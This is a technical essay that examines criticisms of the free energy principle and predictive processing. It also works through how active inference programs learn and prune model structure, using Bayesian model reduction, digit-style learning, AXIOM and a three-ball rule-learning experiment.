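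This proposal conflicts with the theory in three ways. The expectation that faces are convex takes a lifetime to learn, so the theory should place it high in the hierarchy rather than low. Levels exchange signals only with their neighbours, so a high-level belief can't bypass an imprecise level to shape perception. And predictions from higher levels are supposed to suppress activity in lower ones, but hallucinations require them to excite it. The third conflict may be the easiest to resolve because, as the same two critics mention in a later paper, a top-down signal could excite neurons by suppressing the cells that inhibit them. They also praise the schizophrenia models for making clear predictions, and researchers who called for revisions when the data contradicted those predictions.

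They also object to evidence that could not have counted against predictive coding. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time, and the participant comes to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Limanowski and Blankenburg (2015) compared nine models of how brain areas influence one another during the illusion. The winning model had stronger signals running up from visual and touch areas to an area that combines them. The researchers interpreted these signals as prediction errors and took the result as support for predictive coding.

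Litwin and Miłkowski reply that ordinary accounts of how the brain combines the senses would predict the same thing. They also give equally fluent predictive explanations of the losing models, in which signals run downwards or both ways. The comparison could show which of the nine models was best, but all nine were compatible with predictive processing. As with any fixed list of models, the ranking doesn't cover models left out of it.

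They call the error a consistency fallacy, and say that data support a hypothesis only if it ends up more probable than its rival. That standard is slightly off, because the final probability also depends on the prior. Eight heads in ten tosses support a bent coin over a fair one by a factor of two, even for someone who thought bent coins were rare and still thinks the coin is probably fair. The Bayes factor expresses their point better, because it equals one when two theories predict a result equally well, however closely the result fits either of them.

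### Theories that exclude too little

*Testable or bust* (Miłkowski and Litwin, 2022) focuses on what the theory fails to rule out rather than what it fails to explain. It borrows the cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen's distinction between counterexamples, which happen although the theory does not predict them, and incorrect models, which the theory can produce although they cannot happen. Proponents can dismiss a few counterexamples, since no theory of the mind explains everything. Incorrect models are worse because, as MacKay says of flexible models, the more outcomes a theory allows, the less support it gains when one of them occurs.

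The loosest version of predictive processing covers anything that corrects a model using its errors, including most statistical estimation. Miłkowski and Litwin use the example of a female cricket walking towards a male's song to illustrate how hard this version is to test. On the usual account, she only needs to be sensitive to the sound. A defender of predictive processing can relabel the ascending nerve pathways as carrying errors about the male's position and the descending ones as carrying predictions. All the evidence for the usual account then fits the new one too.

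A stricter version requires the full hierarchy, with separate units for predictions and errors at every level. Miłkowski and Litwin agree that this version is falsifiable in principle, but think researchers use it too freely. For example, Friston and others explained why the visual system has one pathway for what an object is and another for where it is. Knowing what something is doesn't tell you where it is, so a brain that mirrors the causes of its input should handle the two separately. Pitcher and Ungerleider (2021) later presented evidence of a third pathway for perceiving other people's movements and expressions. The explanation can always be extended by adding "who" to "what" and "where". But the third pathway processes faces, as the "what" pathway does, and still responds to them in patients with damage to the "what" pathway's face areas. The pathways therefore do not divide the world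 into independent causes.

Miłkowski and Litwin say that the theory can be adjusted to explain any phenomenon, even an impossible one. The pathways support a weaker charge, that researchers fitted an explanation to an anatomy that turned out to be incomplete. The claim is also in some tension with their earlier paper, which says that models of schizophrenia break the theory's rules, because rules that can be broken must forbid something. Both of their criticisms could be true if modellers ignore the rules when it suits them, but then the fault is in how they apply the theory, and stricter modelling could correct it.

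### What the complete class theorem allows

A more general argument for triviality draws on the complete class theorem, a result in statistical decision theory. Suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time. Someone sees one toss and has to say whether the coin is fair or bent, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. There are four possible rules for choosing an answer based on the toss, leaving aside rules that involve chance.

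| Rule | Chance of error if fair | Chance of error if bent | Prior probability of "bent" for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "fair" | 0 | 1 | Up to 0.38 |
| Say "bent" after heads, "fair" after tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Always say "bent" | 1 | 0 | 0.71 or more |
| Say "fair" after heads, "bent" after tails | 0.5 | 0.8 | None |

A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. The last rule is inadmissible because the second matches it when the coin is fair and beats it when the coin is bent. If the world has finitely many possible states and rules may randomise, then by the theorem every admissible rule is Bayesian, meaning that it minimises expected loss for some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. The loss and the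 probability of the data in each state stay fixed throughout.

Miłkowski and Litwin quote Friston and colleagues (2016), who take the theorem to mean that any behaviour is at least roughly optimal by Bayesian standards under some set of prior preferences. If so, describing behaviour as minimising free energy does not rule out any behaviour. Miłkowski and Litwin doubt this reading in a footnote, but build on it because modellers rely on it.

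The coin example supports the footnote. With the loss fixed, no prior makes the last rule the best one, so the theorem doesn't cover that rule. To make it optimal, we have to change something the theorem holds constant, for example by supposing that the person wants to be wrong or believes that bent coins favour tails. If such changes are allowed after the fact, we don't need the theorem, because any behaviour is optimal under a loss of zero for whatever the person did and one for everything else.

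The triviality argument defeats the claim that behaviour minimises free energy under some model or other, but not the claim that it does so under a particular model whose prior and preferences the researcher fixed beforehand. The same is true of expected utility theory, and researchers usually respond by estimating a person's prior and preferences in one task and using them to predict behaviour in another. This is difficult because several combinations of prior and loss may fit the first task equally well. The theorem is also about choices, so it doesn't show that claims about what neurons compute are empty.

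Gershman makes a similar point about converting utilities to probabilities. One can always write a utility as a log probability, but it is an empirical question whether the preferences someone's behaviour reveals match their beliefs about what will happen.

### Principles, theories and where the credit goes

Defenders reply that nobody should try to falsify the free energy principle. Their reply rests on a distinction, described by Gershman, between principles and theories. A principle is a set of consistent statements in a formal system, which no experiment can refute. A theory adds correspondences between those statements and things in the world, and it fails if they lead to false predictions. Hohwy, quoted in *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms* (Piekarski, 2023), calls the free energy principle a "regulatory principle" that guides the building of process theories.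 On this view, the problems with the schizophrenia models count only against one process theory.

The reply is fair, but if experiments cannot count against the principle, they cannot count in its favour either, so its advocates cannot cite the spread of successful models as evidence for it. The principle's own mathematics was also incomplete at first. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a student who had worked with Friston, reports finding that the principle was a physicist's intuition that did not yet have rigorous foundations, and sets out to supply them. This gap affects the broad claim about systems that persist, but not the proof that F bounds surprise.

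Advocates also disagree about what their models are for. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff describe a field split between people who regard free energy models as roughly accurate descriptions and those who see them as useful fictions for generating predictions. Piekarski takes the first side, arguing that variational free energy is a real constraint on the brain's mechanisms. He cites the philosopher Daniel Williams for the opposite view, that inferring a constraint on mechanisms from the free energy principle relies on an equivocation.

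Gershman separates the theory into its assumptions. If a free energy model fails, the fault may lie in the assumption that the brain is Bayesian, in the particular approximation, or in the generative model, and researchers need to know which. The table shows what he thinks follows from different sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | What follows | Compared with other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No actions, any q allowed | Exact Bayesian inference | Shared with every Bayesian account |
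| No actions, hidden quantities independent under q | Systematic errors, such as effects of the order of the data | Differs from exact inference |
| Layered model, independent Gaussian beliefs, quadratic approximation, gradient descent | Predictive coding | Goes beyond the general Bayesian account |
| Exact posterior, actions fully determine outcomes | Seeking information | Shared with Bayesian accounts of information gathering |
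| Exact posterior, outcomes partly random | Seeking information and avoiding unpredictable outcomes | Differs from seeking information alone |
| Utilities equal to log probabilities | Planning as inference | A restatement of Bayesian decision theory |

The theory's distinctive predictions come from its added assumptions, while minimising free energy in general is common to all Bayesian accounts. Even the critical essay *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* endorses the idea that the human cortex has a generative model that learns from its prediction errors, and adds that this is uncontroversial well outside the free energy literature. Evidence for that idea is therefore weak evidence for the principle.

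### Three theories of dopamine

Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, ask whether predictive processing, in its free energy form, has replaced the theories it is supposed to unify. They say that anyone who calls it a grand unifying theory is committed to three claims: it explains many phenomena with a few patterns of argument, each phenomenon has exactly one adequate explanation, and other theories reduce to it. Explanatory pluralists deny the second claim, because different questions about the same phenomenon may need different explanations.

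Their test case is dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal one another. One hypothesis links it to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure and motivation in depression and schizophrenia. Another says that it makes cues attractive, so that animals want things whether or not they like them. A third says that bursts of dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Each hypothesis has evidence behind it and its own users, from psychiatrists to computational modellers.

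Friston and colleagues proposed that dopamine instead encodes precision, and that prior beliefs about which states to expect can replace the idea of reward. They linked this proposal to the second hypothesis through salience. Colombo and Wright object that how strongly a cue attracts and how reliable a signal is are different things, which researchers study with different experiments. They add that the proposal cannot explain why levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine, makes people happier about rewards. To show that rival theories really reduce to their own, advocates would have to restate each rival, derive a corrected version of it from their theory, and map that version back onto the original. Colombo and Wright say that nobody has attempted this.

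They are right that advocates had asserted the reduction without demonstrating it, but their positive case for pluralism is weaker. They infer pluralism from the fact that several successful hypotheses coexist, which would also happen in a field that had not yet found the right one. Their own evidence shows the hypotheses converging, since some modellers now define a cue's magnetism as the future reward it predicts, which ties the second hypothesis to the third. That could be the start of a unified theory of dopamine, but the theory would be built on reward, which the free energy account is meant to eliminate.

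### One scheme, several algorithms

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, whose 2019 paper Piekarski discusses, suggests a middle position between a single mechanism and a mere vocabulary. The brain may contain many separate mechanisms that share a predictive template. Researchers would fill in the template differently for each mechanism, using the free energy principle as a guide to finding the mechanisms. He concedes that the principle constrains the causal organisation of living things only very loosely, and may make no substantial commitments about it.

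Gładziejewski does treat the shared template as some evidence. When two explanations fit the facts equally well, he thinks we should give more credence to the one that follows a pattern found elsewhere. In Bayesian terms, past successes raise the prior for the next model of the same kind. This is reasonable if the past cases really were successes, but cases that were only consistent with the data, as in the rubber hand study, should not raise the prior much, however many there are.

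*Schema-Centred Unity and Process-Centred Pluralism of the Predictive Mind* (Poth, 2022) makes the middle position more precise by using the philosopher David Danks's distinction between two kinds of unity. Theories have schema-centred unity if they share an abstract structure. For example, all Bayesian models have a prior and a likelihood. Theories have process-centred unity if the same system carries out the same operations in different tasks. Danks's example is ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that uses the same kind of if-then rules for memory, problem solving and many other tasks.

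Poth finds schema-centred unity in predictive processing but no process-centred unity, because researchers use at least five different algorithms under that name. For example, Rao and Ballard's model of vision subtracts the prediction from the input, so an input of 10 and a prediction of 8 give an error of 2. Spratling's model of attention divides the input by the prediction, which gives 1.25. If both numbers are ten times as large, the first error grows to 20 and the second stays at 1.25. Rao and Ballard's model also passes predictions down the hierarchy and errors up, while Spratling's does the reverse. A brain might run both, but Poth sees no account of how they would work together in a task that needs vision and attention at once.

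Poth objects to the unificatory claims because the part that unifies is not the part that explains. The scheme of minimising prediction error is simple and wide in scope but yields no definite predictions by itself. Those come from the algorithms, which conflict with one another. She still thinks the scheme is a useful heuristic because it narrows the range of algorithms worth trying, encourages researchers to borrow methods from statistics and machine learning, and helps them organise scattered findings. *Cognitive Science in Search of Unity*, the summary of a project at Miłkowski's institute, IFiS PAN, takes a similar view from the sceptics' side. It denies that predictive processing is a grand unifying theory but says that such frameworks offer guidance towards one. Shared mathematics can thus help people build and compare models without explaining why any particular model is right.

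Facchin and Viola (2025) raise a more recent objection from anatomy in *Structure and function in the predictive brain*. They argue that if every part of the brain does the same job of minimising prediction error, any part should be able to stand in for any other, and we know that it can't. One possible answer is that parts doing the same job may not be interchangeable if they are connected to different things, just as two identical pumps on different pipes cannot take over from each other. Facchin and Viola say that their objection loses its force once advocates stop claiming that minimising prediction error accounts for all cognition.

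### The tests applied to inference and structure learning

The claim that one objective covers inference and structure learning is much narrower than a theory of all cognition, and it does better on the four tests. It is general as a statistical claim because it applies to any model that gives a joint probability to data and hidden quantities. It is less simple than its one-line formula, because the analyst must also supply a list of structures, a prior over them and a permitted form for q.

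The free energy account is homogeneous, because an error in one part affects the others. When a reasoner fails to learn the bias of a coin within model B, the probability of B drops from 0.674 to 0.044. The account is also systematic. Litwin and Miłkowski accept that a unified theory need not make new predictions, as Copernicus's at first did not, as long as it supports new inferences about how phenomena are connected. Dividing the bound gap into errors about structure, parameters and states supports such inferences. For instance, one can calculate how much committing to a single structure too early increases free energy.

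Homogeneity is harder to establish for a brain. Suppose experimenters found that neural activity lowers free energy over states, but that connections grow and die according to how often they are used, regardless of the effect on free energy. The claim about perception would hold while the claim about structure failed, which makes the combined claim look like two separate theories. Poth's test is stricter, because both processes could lower free energy and still fail it if they did so by unrelated operations.

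Gershman asks what is distinctive about the free energy objective. It departs from exact Bayesian inference only when q approximates the posterior poorly. Suppose people watch ten tosses of the coin with eight heads, but a distraction stops them from learning the bias within model B, so they keep treating every bias as equally likely. If they judge the two models by free energy, they should become almost certain that the coin is fair. If they judge each model by how well it predicted each toss, they should stay at even odds, because model B with an unlearned bias gives heads a probability of one half every time, as the fair coin does.

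## How active inference programs choose a structure

A program that minimised free energy over states, parameters and structure all at once would have to keep every candidate structure in memory, each with its own beliefs about parameters, and update them all after every observation. Active inference programs usually keep one working model instead and change it occasionally, removing parts that turn out not to be needed to explain the data or adding a part when an observation fits badly. Some of the rules for these changes follow directly from free energy, while others hardly use it.

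### Removing parts without refitting

*Bayesian model reduction* (Friston, Parr and Zeidman, 2018) describes a quick way to score simpler versions of a model that a program has already fitted. The simpler version must keep the same likelihood, p(x | θ), and differ only in its prior, but it can still remove a parameter by using a prior that holds it at zero.

Write p(θ) for the original prior and p′(θ) for the new one. The new model's evidence is the average of the likelihood under the new prior:

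p′(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p′(θ) dθ

Bayes' rule for the original model, rearranged, gives the likelihood as p(θ | x) p(x) / p(θ). Putting this into the integral and dividing by p(x) gives

p′(x) / p(x) = ∫ p(θ | x) [ p′(θ) / p(θ) ] dθ

The ratio of the two evidences is therefore the posterior expectation of the ratio of the new prior to the old one. The likelihood cancels, so the program doesn't have to revisit the data or fit the new model.

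We can check this on the coin. After eight heads and two tails, model B's posterior density is 495 θ⁸(1 − θ)². Model A, the fair coin, is model B with a new prior that puts all its probability on a bias of 0.5. The expectation is then B's posterior density at 0.5 divided by its prior density there, which is (495/1024)/1, or about 0.483. Dividing A's evidence of 1/1024 by B's evidence of 1/495 gives the same result.

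Statisticians know this special case as the Savage–Dickey density ratio, after a 1971 paper by Dickey. *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio* (2020) warns that when a model has parameters besides the one under test, the ratio is correct only if the simpler model's prior for them is the one that the fuller model implies, which may not be a sensible prior. The formula above has no such restriction, since p′ can be any prior over all the parameters, provided that p does not rule out values that p′ allows. But every candidate must be a reduced form of one parent model. Model B contains the fair coin but not the bag of two coins, because it has no parameter for a second coin's bias.

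Most active inference programs use discrete models, whose parameters are tables of probabilities. The program's beliefs about each table take the form of counts, which define a Dirichlet distribution. For a coin, the counts (1, 1) give the uniform prior, and each toss adds one to the count for heads or tails. Let a be the old prior counts, a′ the new ones and n the counts from the data. The change in log evidence is

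ln p′(x) − ln p(x) = ln Beta(a) − ln Beta(a′) + ln Beta(a′ + n) − ln Beta(a + n)

where Beta is the multivariate beta function, the constant that makes a Dirichlet distribution integrate to one. A prior of (5, 5), which leans towards fairness, has 0.88 times the evidence of the uniform prior after the ten tosses. As the two equal counts grow without limit, the ratio falls to 0.483, the value for an exactly fair coin. Setting a count to zero removes an outcome altogether. If all ten tosses had been heads, removing tails would have raised the log evidence by 2.40 nats.

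Friston and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. They generated observations from ten explanatory variables, fitted a regression with those ten and ten irrelevant ones, and let a program search for variables to remove. The program scored thousands of reduced models in a few seconds and removed all ten irrelevant variables, along with one real one whose effect was too small to detect through the noise. The best model received a probability of 84% and the next best 14.6%. Those probabilities compare only the 256 models in the last round of the search, out of the more than one million possible subsets of the twenty variables.

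In another test, the data came from five clusters and the program began with eight. Model reduction removed two and stopped at six. The program reached five only because its designers had added a rule that merged any two clusters less than three nats apart.

A real program has only the approximate posterior q and the free energy F, so it uses q in place of the exact posterior and −F in place of ln p(x). The result can be very sensitive to errors in q. Consider the overconfident q for model B, the posterior that would be right after 80 heads in 100 tosses. Its bound gap is only 0.66 nats. But its density at 0.5 is about 0.00000004, so model reduction would give odds of 23 million to one against the fair coin, when the true odds are about two to one. That is an error of 16 nats in the log evidence ratio. It arises because model reduction evaluates q far out in its tail, where a small bound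 gap guarantees very little. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests for links between variables. A posterior that is too narrow overstates the evidence against a link if it peaks near zero, and understates it if it peaks elsewhere.

### Choosing a prior after seeing the data

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* presents both inference and model reduction as ways of minimising free energy. Inference looks for the best approximate posterior q under a fixed prior. Once all the data are in, model reduction looks for a better prior for those same data, and can lower complexity by choosing one that is closer to the posterior.

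With no limit on the choice, this overfits. Suppose we use model B's posterior after the ten tosses as the new prior. Complexity falls to zero, and F falls from 6.20 to 5.46. Updating q under the new prior lowers F to 5.33, and repeating the whole procedure lowers it to 5.20. Each round counts the same ten tosses again. The prior narrows towards a spike at 0.8, and F approaches 5.00 nats, the surprise of the tosses under the best-fitting bias.

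The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it can't exceed the likelihood of the best-fitting parameters. A prior reaches that maximum by putting all its probability on those parameters. If the prior can be chosen freely, maximizing the evidence is therefore equivalent to maximum likelihood, and averaging no longer protects against overfitting.

Model reduction avoids this if the candidates are few and fixed in advance. A model that sets a variable's effect to zero is a safe candidate because the value zero wasn't chosen from the data. A model that sets the bias to exactly 0.8 is not safe when it is proposed after the tosses, but the formula still gives it 3.3 times the evidence of B.

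### Adding parts when an observation does not fit

Model reduction needs a parent model large enough to contain the structure being sought, whereas model expansion starts with a small model and adds to it. In 2020, Smith and colleagues published an early version of expansion, in which a simulated agent learned to tell kinds of animal apart. The agent's model included spare slots, which were possible values of the hidden state that initially gave equal probability to every observation.

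An agent starts using an empty slot when an observation fits its learned categories poorly. Suppose that each animal has three features with two possible values each, and that each feature value expected under a learned category has a probability of 0.95. An animal that matches the category on one feature and differs on the other two has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002. Under the empty slot, its probability is 1/8, which is over fifty times as high. An animal that matches on all three features has a probability of 0.86 under the learned category, so the slot stays empty. The agent needs no special rule for adding categories. It infers a latent state as usual, assigns the unfamiliar animal to the empty slot, and then learns the slot's features. The model's set of states never changes, though, so critics can object that this is learning within a fixed structure.

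Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised structure learning*, do change the set. For each new observation, their program compares the current model with one that has an extra part, such as one more latent state. The current model attributes the observation to the most likely state it already has, and the larger model attributes it to the new state. The log of the odds in favour of growing is

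gain in log evidence + difference in log prior between the two models

with variational free energy standing in for log evidence. An even prior would be wrong here, because the longer a program has been running, the less likely it is that the next observation is of a new kind. The prior comes partly from expected free energy, which in this setting favours models whose states say more about the observations.

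The paper's equation and algorithm apply slightly different rules. The equation allows a large gain in evidence to outweigh a small loss on the prior, while the algorithm requires the larger model to do better on each separately. If a new state raised the log evidence by 5 nats but scored 0.1 nats worse on expected free energy, the equation would accept it and the algorithm would reject it.

Friston and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They told the program which digit each training image showed, and it had to discover the styles of writing that digit. They assumed that each digit has 128 styles. If the program has found n of them, the prior odds that the next image has a familiar style are n to 128 − n. These odds favour a new style by 2.47 nats when 10 styles are known, and a familiar one by 1.27 nats when 100 are known. The number 128 is their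 guess, and they mention that one could repeat the procedure with other numbers.

After 2,048 examples of each digit, the program had found about 50 common styles for most digits, plus others that occurred only once or twice. The digit 1 had the fewest styles. The program classified about 96% of 10,000 test images correctly, compared with over 99% for the best machine-learning systems. Friston and colleagues then used model reduction to remove 65,448 of the model's 2.3 million parameters. The log evidence rose by 5.53 nats per pixel, but accuracy rose only from 96.12% to 96.14%, or two more images.

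The order of the images also affects the result, because the program decides about each one as it arrives and doesn't keep the rejected alternative. If the images were independent, an ideal Bayesian that kept a distribution over structures would reach the same beliefs whatever the order.

### Growing first and reducing afterwards

More recent programs combine the two approaches. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns a small arcade game from scratch. A ball bounces around a grid of 12 by 9 pixels, and the player moves a paddle to hit targets and avoid bombs. The game has 69,984 possible states and 258,552 transitions between them.

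The program first watches 10,000 frames of random play. It groups the pixels and other signals that tend to vary together, with at most 32 in a group. Within each group, it creates a new latent state for every pattern that lies more than about one nat from the patterns already stored. It does this without comparing evidence.

Next, the program processes further random play but learns only from sequences that contain a reward. After each sequence, it deletes transitions into states that bring a penalty. It also deletes any state that neither leads to a goal nor follows from one within 32 transitions. In the last phase, the program chooses its own moves and continues to grow and prune. Friston and colleagues report that expert play requires only about 1,000 transitions, or 0.4% of those the game allows.

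This reduction differs from the one on the coin. A transition that often occurs in random play and ends in a lost ball helps to predict the data, so model evidence would favour keeping it. The program deletes it because it doesn't help reach a goal. The resulting model may be excellent for playing the game, but it isn't the one that best explains the data.

*AXIOM* (2025) presents a more general game-playing program of the same name. AXIOM contains four mixture models, which sort pixels into objects, objects into types, movements into patterns such as falling or bouncing, and situations into kinds of interaction. Each mixture starts small and grows by the same rule. For every new data point, AXIOM computes the expected log probability under each existing component. It gives the point to the best one, unless that score is below

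ln p₀(y) + ln α

where p₀(y) is the probability of the point under an empty component and α sets the program's readiness to grow. If the score falls short, AXIOM creates a new component, up to a fixed maximum.

The value of α can determine whether AXIOM's rule adds a component. If the existing component is the coin with eight heads and two tails, and the next toss is tails, the toss has an expected log probability of −1.52 under that component and a log probability of −0.69 under an empty one. The rule would attribute the toss to a new coin if α is 1, because the threshold is then −0.69, but to the existing coin if α is 0.1, which lowers the threshold to −3.00.

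Every 500 frames, AXIOM samples up to 2,000 components of the interaction model and tries merging them. It keeps a merger only if this lowers the expected free energy of the model's predictions about rewards and movements, measured on data the model itself generates. Merging lets the program generalise from single events. For instance, it can combine several records of losing points when a ball hit the floor into one rule about the whole floor.

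The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games with 10,000 steps of play each. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, tied for highest in two, and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive. The researchers also ran AXIOM without merging. The table shows average total rewards for five of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | Better of BBF and DreamerV3 |
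|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 45 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 6 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 168 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −27 |

Merging accounts for most of AXIOM's score in Gold and Hunt, where the same event can happen in many places. In Cross it seems to hurt, although scores there varied widely from run to run. According to the researchers, early merging makes the program underestimate how much it still has to learn, so it explores too little. An agent that simplifies its model too early can therefore miss data that it would have gathered with the more complicated model. The researchers also list as a limitation that they built in AXIOM's basic assumptions, such as that scenes consist of objects, instead of having the program discover them.

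### The three-ball experiment

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston and six colleagues, December 2025) goes further by letting an agent choose its observations to find out which structure is right. On each trial, the agent faces three balls, at left, centre and right. Each is randomly red, green or blue, and the agent sees only the one it is looking at. It can also name a colour and learn whether that was correct. It has five moves per trial.

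The colour of the centre ball determines the correct answer. If it is red, the answer is the left ball's colour. If it is blue, the answer is the right ball's colour, and if it is green, the answer is green. The agent already knows how looking works and what colours the balls can be, and lacks only the rule that connects the situation to the feedback.

The agent starts with 81 candidate rules, all equally probable, each represented by a table of Dirichlet counts. It averages the 81 tables to make its prior and adds to the counts as feedback arrives. It uses model reduction to calculate the probability of each rule from these counts. It chooses its moves partly for the information it expects them to provide about ball colours, the counts and which rule is true. When the log odds of the best rule against all the others combined exceed 16 nats, or about nine million to one, the agent adopts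 that rule and drops the rest. It then stops experimenting with answers and tries to be correct.

In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent adopted the true rule on trial 18. Across 64 runs, it most often took about 14 trials. The quickest successes took nine, and some took more than 40. The researchers repeated the runs with the same balls but removed some of the agent's incentives to seek information. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

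| The agent seeks information about | Mean trials to find the rule | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ball colours, counts and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| Ball colours only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| Nothing | About half the runs failed within 64 trials | 51 |

Seeking information clearly helped. But the comparison between the first two rows removes the interest in counts and the interest in rules together, so it can't show how much the interest in rules contributed. The evidence for that contribution is a single sequence of trials, in which an agent that ignored information about rules was still undecided between two rules after 32 trials. The averages also treat every failure as a discovery on trial 64, which understates how serious failing is.

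In one of the 64 runs, the agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials. The paper treats this as an ordinary risk of jumping to conclusions and suggests that it could be useful for studying schizophrenia. The mistake looks more serious than that, because it suggests that the computed odds overstate the evidence. If the odds were accurate, an agent that waits for odds of nine million to one should make this mistake in far fewer than one run in ten thousand.

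The way the agent counts may be part of the reason. If it hasn't looked at a ball, it divides each piece of feedback among the colours the ball might have. A third of a "correct" can then go to an arrangement for which, under the true rule, the feedback would be "incorrect", so the agent partly counts an outcome that never happened. Candidate rules give impossible outcomes counts at or near zero, and the paper mentions 1/32 as a suitable small value. With that value, the misplaced third of a count penalises the true rule by about 2.5 nats. A few such errors would matter even with a threshold of 16.

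### From 2⁴³² rules to 81

The agent needed so few trials because its designers had already excluded nearly every possible rule. The three balls have 27 arrangements, and the agent can look in four places (including a starting point) and make four choices (including no choice). That gives 27 × 4 × 4 = 432 situations. If each could independently be correct or incorrect, there would be 2⁴³² possible rules, a number with 131 digits.

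The designers reduced this number by assuming various symmetries:

| Assumption | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Any situation may be correct or incorrect | 2⁴³² |
| For each arrangement of balls, exactly one combination of looking and choosing is correct | 16²⁷ |
| The correct colour always matches one of the balls, and the arrangement decides which | 3²⁷ |
| The colour of a single ball decides which ball to match | 3 × 3³ = 81 |

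16²⁷ equals 2¹⁰⁸, not 2³¹ as the paper states. The paper also says the number is larger than Avogadro's number, which is true of 2¹⁰⁸ but not 2³¹.

Picking one rule out of 2⁴³² takes 432 bits of information, while picking one out of 81 takes 6.3. The symmetry assumptions therefore supplied almost 426 bits, and the trials supplied the rest. The assumptions are reasonable for a puzzle, and a program can generate the 81 rules automatically, but only because someone built the model to use the same labels for the colours of the balls and the colours the agent can choose.

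Other assumptions would have been equally easy to defend. For example, if each colour of the deciding ball had to point to a different location, only 18 rules would remain. The true rule is among them, so the agent would probably have found it sooner, but this assumption would also have excluded rules as simple as "always match the left ball".

The set of 81 is flawed because it repeats some of these simple rules. "Always match the left ball" appears three times, because if every colour points left, it doesn't matter which ball decides. The same goes for the centre and the right, so nine entries collapse into three and the set has 75 distinct rules, not the 79 given in a footnote in the paper. If "always match the left ball" were true, its three copies would share the probability equally. None could rise above one third, so the agent would never commit to a rule, however many trials it saw.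 The duplicates wouldn't harm a Bayesian who averages over hypotheses, but they can prevent a program from choosing a rule if it waits for one hypothesis to dominate.

### Two free energies in one program

While it gathers evidence, the three-ball agent minimises a free energy F that treats the 81 rules as one model, whose prior counts ā are the average of the separate rules' counts a_m. The paper's appendix compares F with F\*, which keeps the rules separate and includes beliefs about them as a distribution q(m). The agent does not minimise F\* at this stage.

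Averaging models' counts can give different predictions from averaging their beliefs. For example, one model of a coin might have prior counts of (9, 1) for heads and tails, which make heads likely, and another might have (1, 9), which make tails likely. Averaging the counts gives (5, 5), which implies a roughly fair coin. Averaging the counts and keeping the models separate both give the first toss an even chance of heads. After one head, the averaged counts give heads a probability of 0.55 on the next toss, while keeping the models separate gives 0.84, because the first toss has made the heads-leaning model much more likely.

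F and F\* are thus upper bounds on the surprise of the data under two different generative models. The appendix states that F\* is never less than F when beliefs about the models stay at their prior, q(m) = p(m). Its proof relies on the digamma function being concave. The expression in question is a difference of two digamma functions, though, and that need not be concave. The inequality is still true, and one can show it another way. The log density of a Dirichlet distribution is a part that is linear in the counts, minus ln Beta of the counts. When one averages over the models, the linear parts cancel and leave

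F\* − F = Σ p(m) ln Beta(a_m) − ln Beta(ā)

The log of the beta function is convex, so its value at an average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. The difference therefore can't be negative. For the two coin models, the difference is ln 70, or 4.25 nats, whatever the data and the beliefs about the coin's bias.

The inequality doesn't show which of the two generative models explains the data better. After eight heads and two tails, the averaged counts give a surprise of 6.33 nats and the separate models give 6.47, so the averaged version fits slightly better. After ten heads, the surprises are 4.53 and 1.44 nats, and the separate models fit much better. The inequality can also fail once q(m) is allowed to change, and changing q(m) is the purpose of structure learning. With ten heads, shifting q(m) to the model that favors heads lowers F\* from 8.77 to 1.44,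 well below F.

The appendix describes the agent's final adoption of a rule as a one-off approximation to continuous inference over models. This is fair if the odds are accurate when the agent adopts the rule. Until then, the agent learns under a model that matches none of its hypotheses, and it evaluates those hypotheses separately through model reduction. The program uses free energy at both stages, but it does not minimize a single free energy from beginning to end.

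### What the programs need besides free energy

All these programs depend on choices that their designers make before any data arrive.

| Program | Candidate structures | Prior over them | Threshold for a change | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a regression | The full model with some variables switched off | Even | Any rise in evidence | After fitting |
| Digit styles | The current model, with or without one more style | Expected free energy and a guess of 128 styles | Even odds | After each image, with pruning at the end |
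| Arcade game | A state for each unique pattern | None stated | One nat between patterns; 32 transitions from a goal | Growth and pruning after each sequence |
| AXIOM | One more component, up to a maximum; mergers | The growth setting α | The score of an empty component; any fall in expected free energy | Growth at every frame, mergers every 500 |
| Three-ball agent | 81 rules | Even | 16 nats | One commitment, when the odds allow |

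A larger generative model could include the candidate structures and their prior, but it is harder to include the threshold and the schedule. A reasoner who minimised F\* exactly would never commit to one structure, because keeping a small probability on the others always gives a lower free energy than setting it to zero. Programs commit because carrying many models takes memory and time, and F has no term for either. To derive the 16-nat threshold or the 500-frame schedule, a designer would have to specify how heavily to penalise computation and errors.

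## Whether the bound ranks models in the right order

Da Costa and colleagues describe the goal of structure learning as finding the generative model with the highest evidence, and then they optimise the variational bound instead. Within one model this substitution is safe, because the surprise does not depend on q. Between models it is less safe, because each model has its own bound gap:

F(A) − F(B) = (surprise of A − surprise of B) + (gap of A − gap of B)

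Free energy ranks two models correctly when the gap between free energy and surprise is the same for both, however large that gap is. The ranking reverses if the gap for the model with more evidence exceeds the other model's gap by more than the difference in their surprise.

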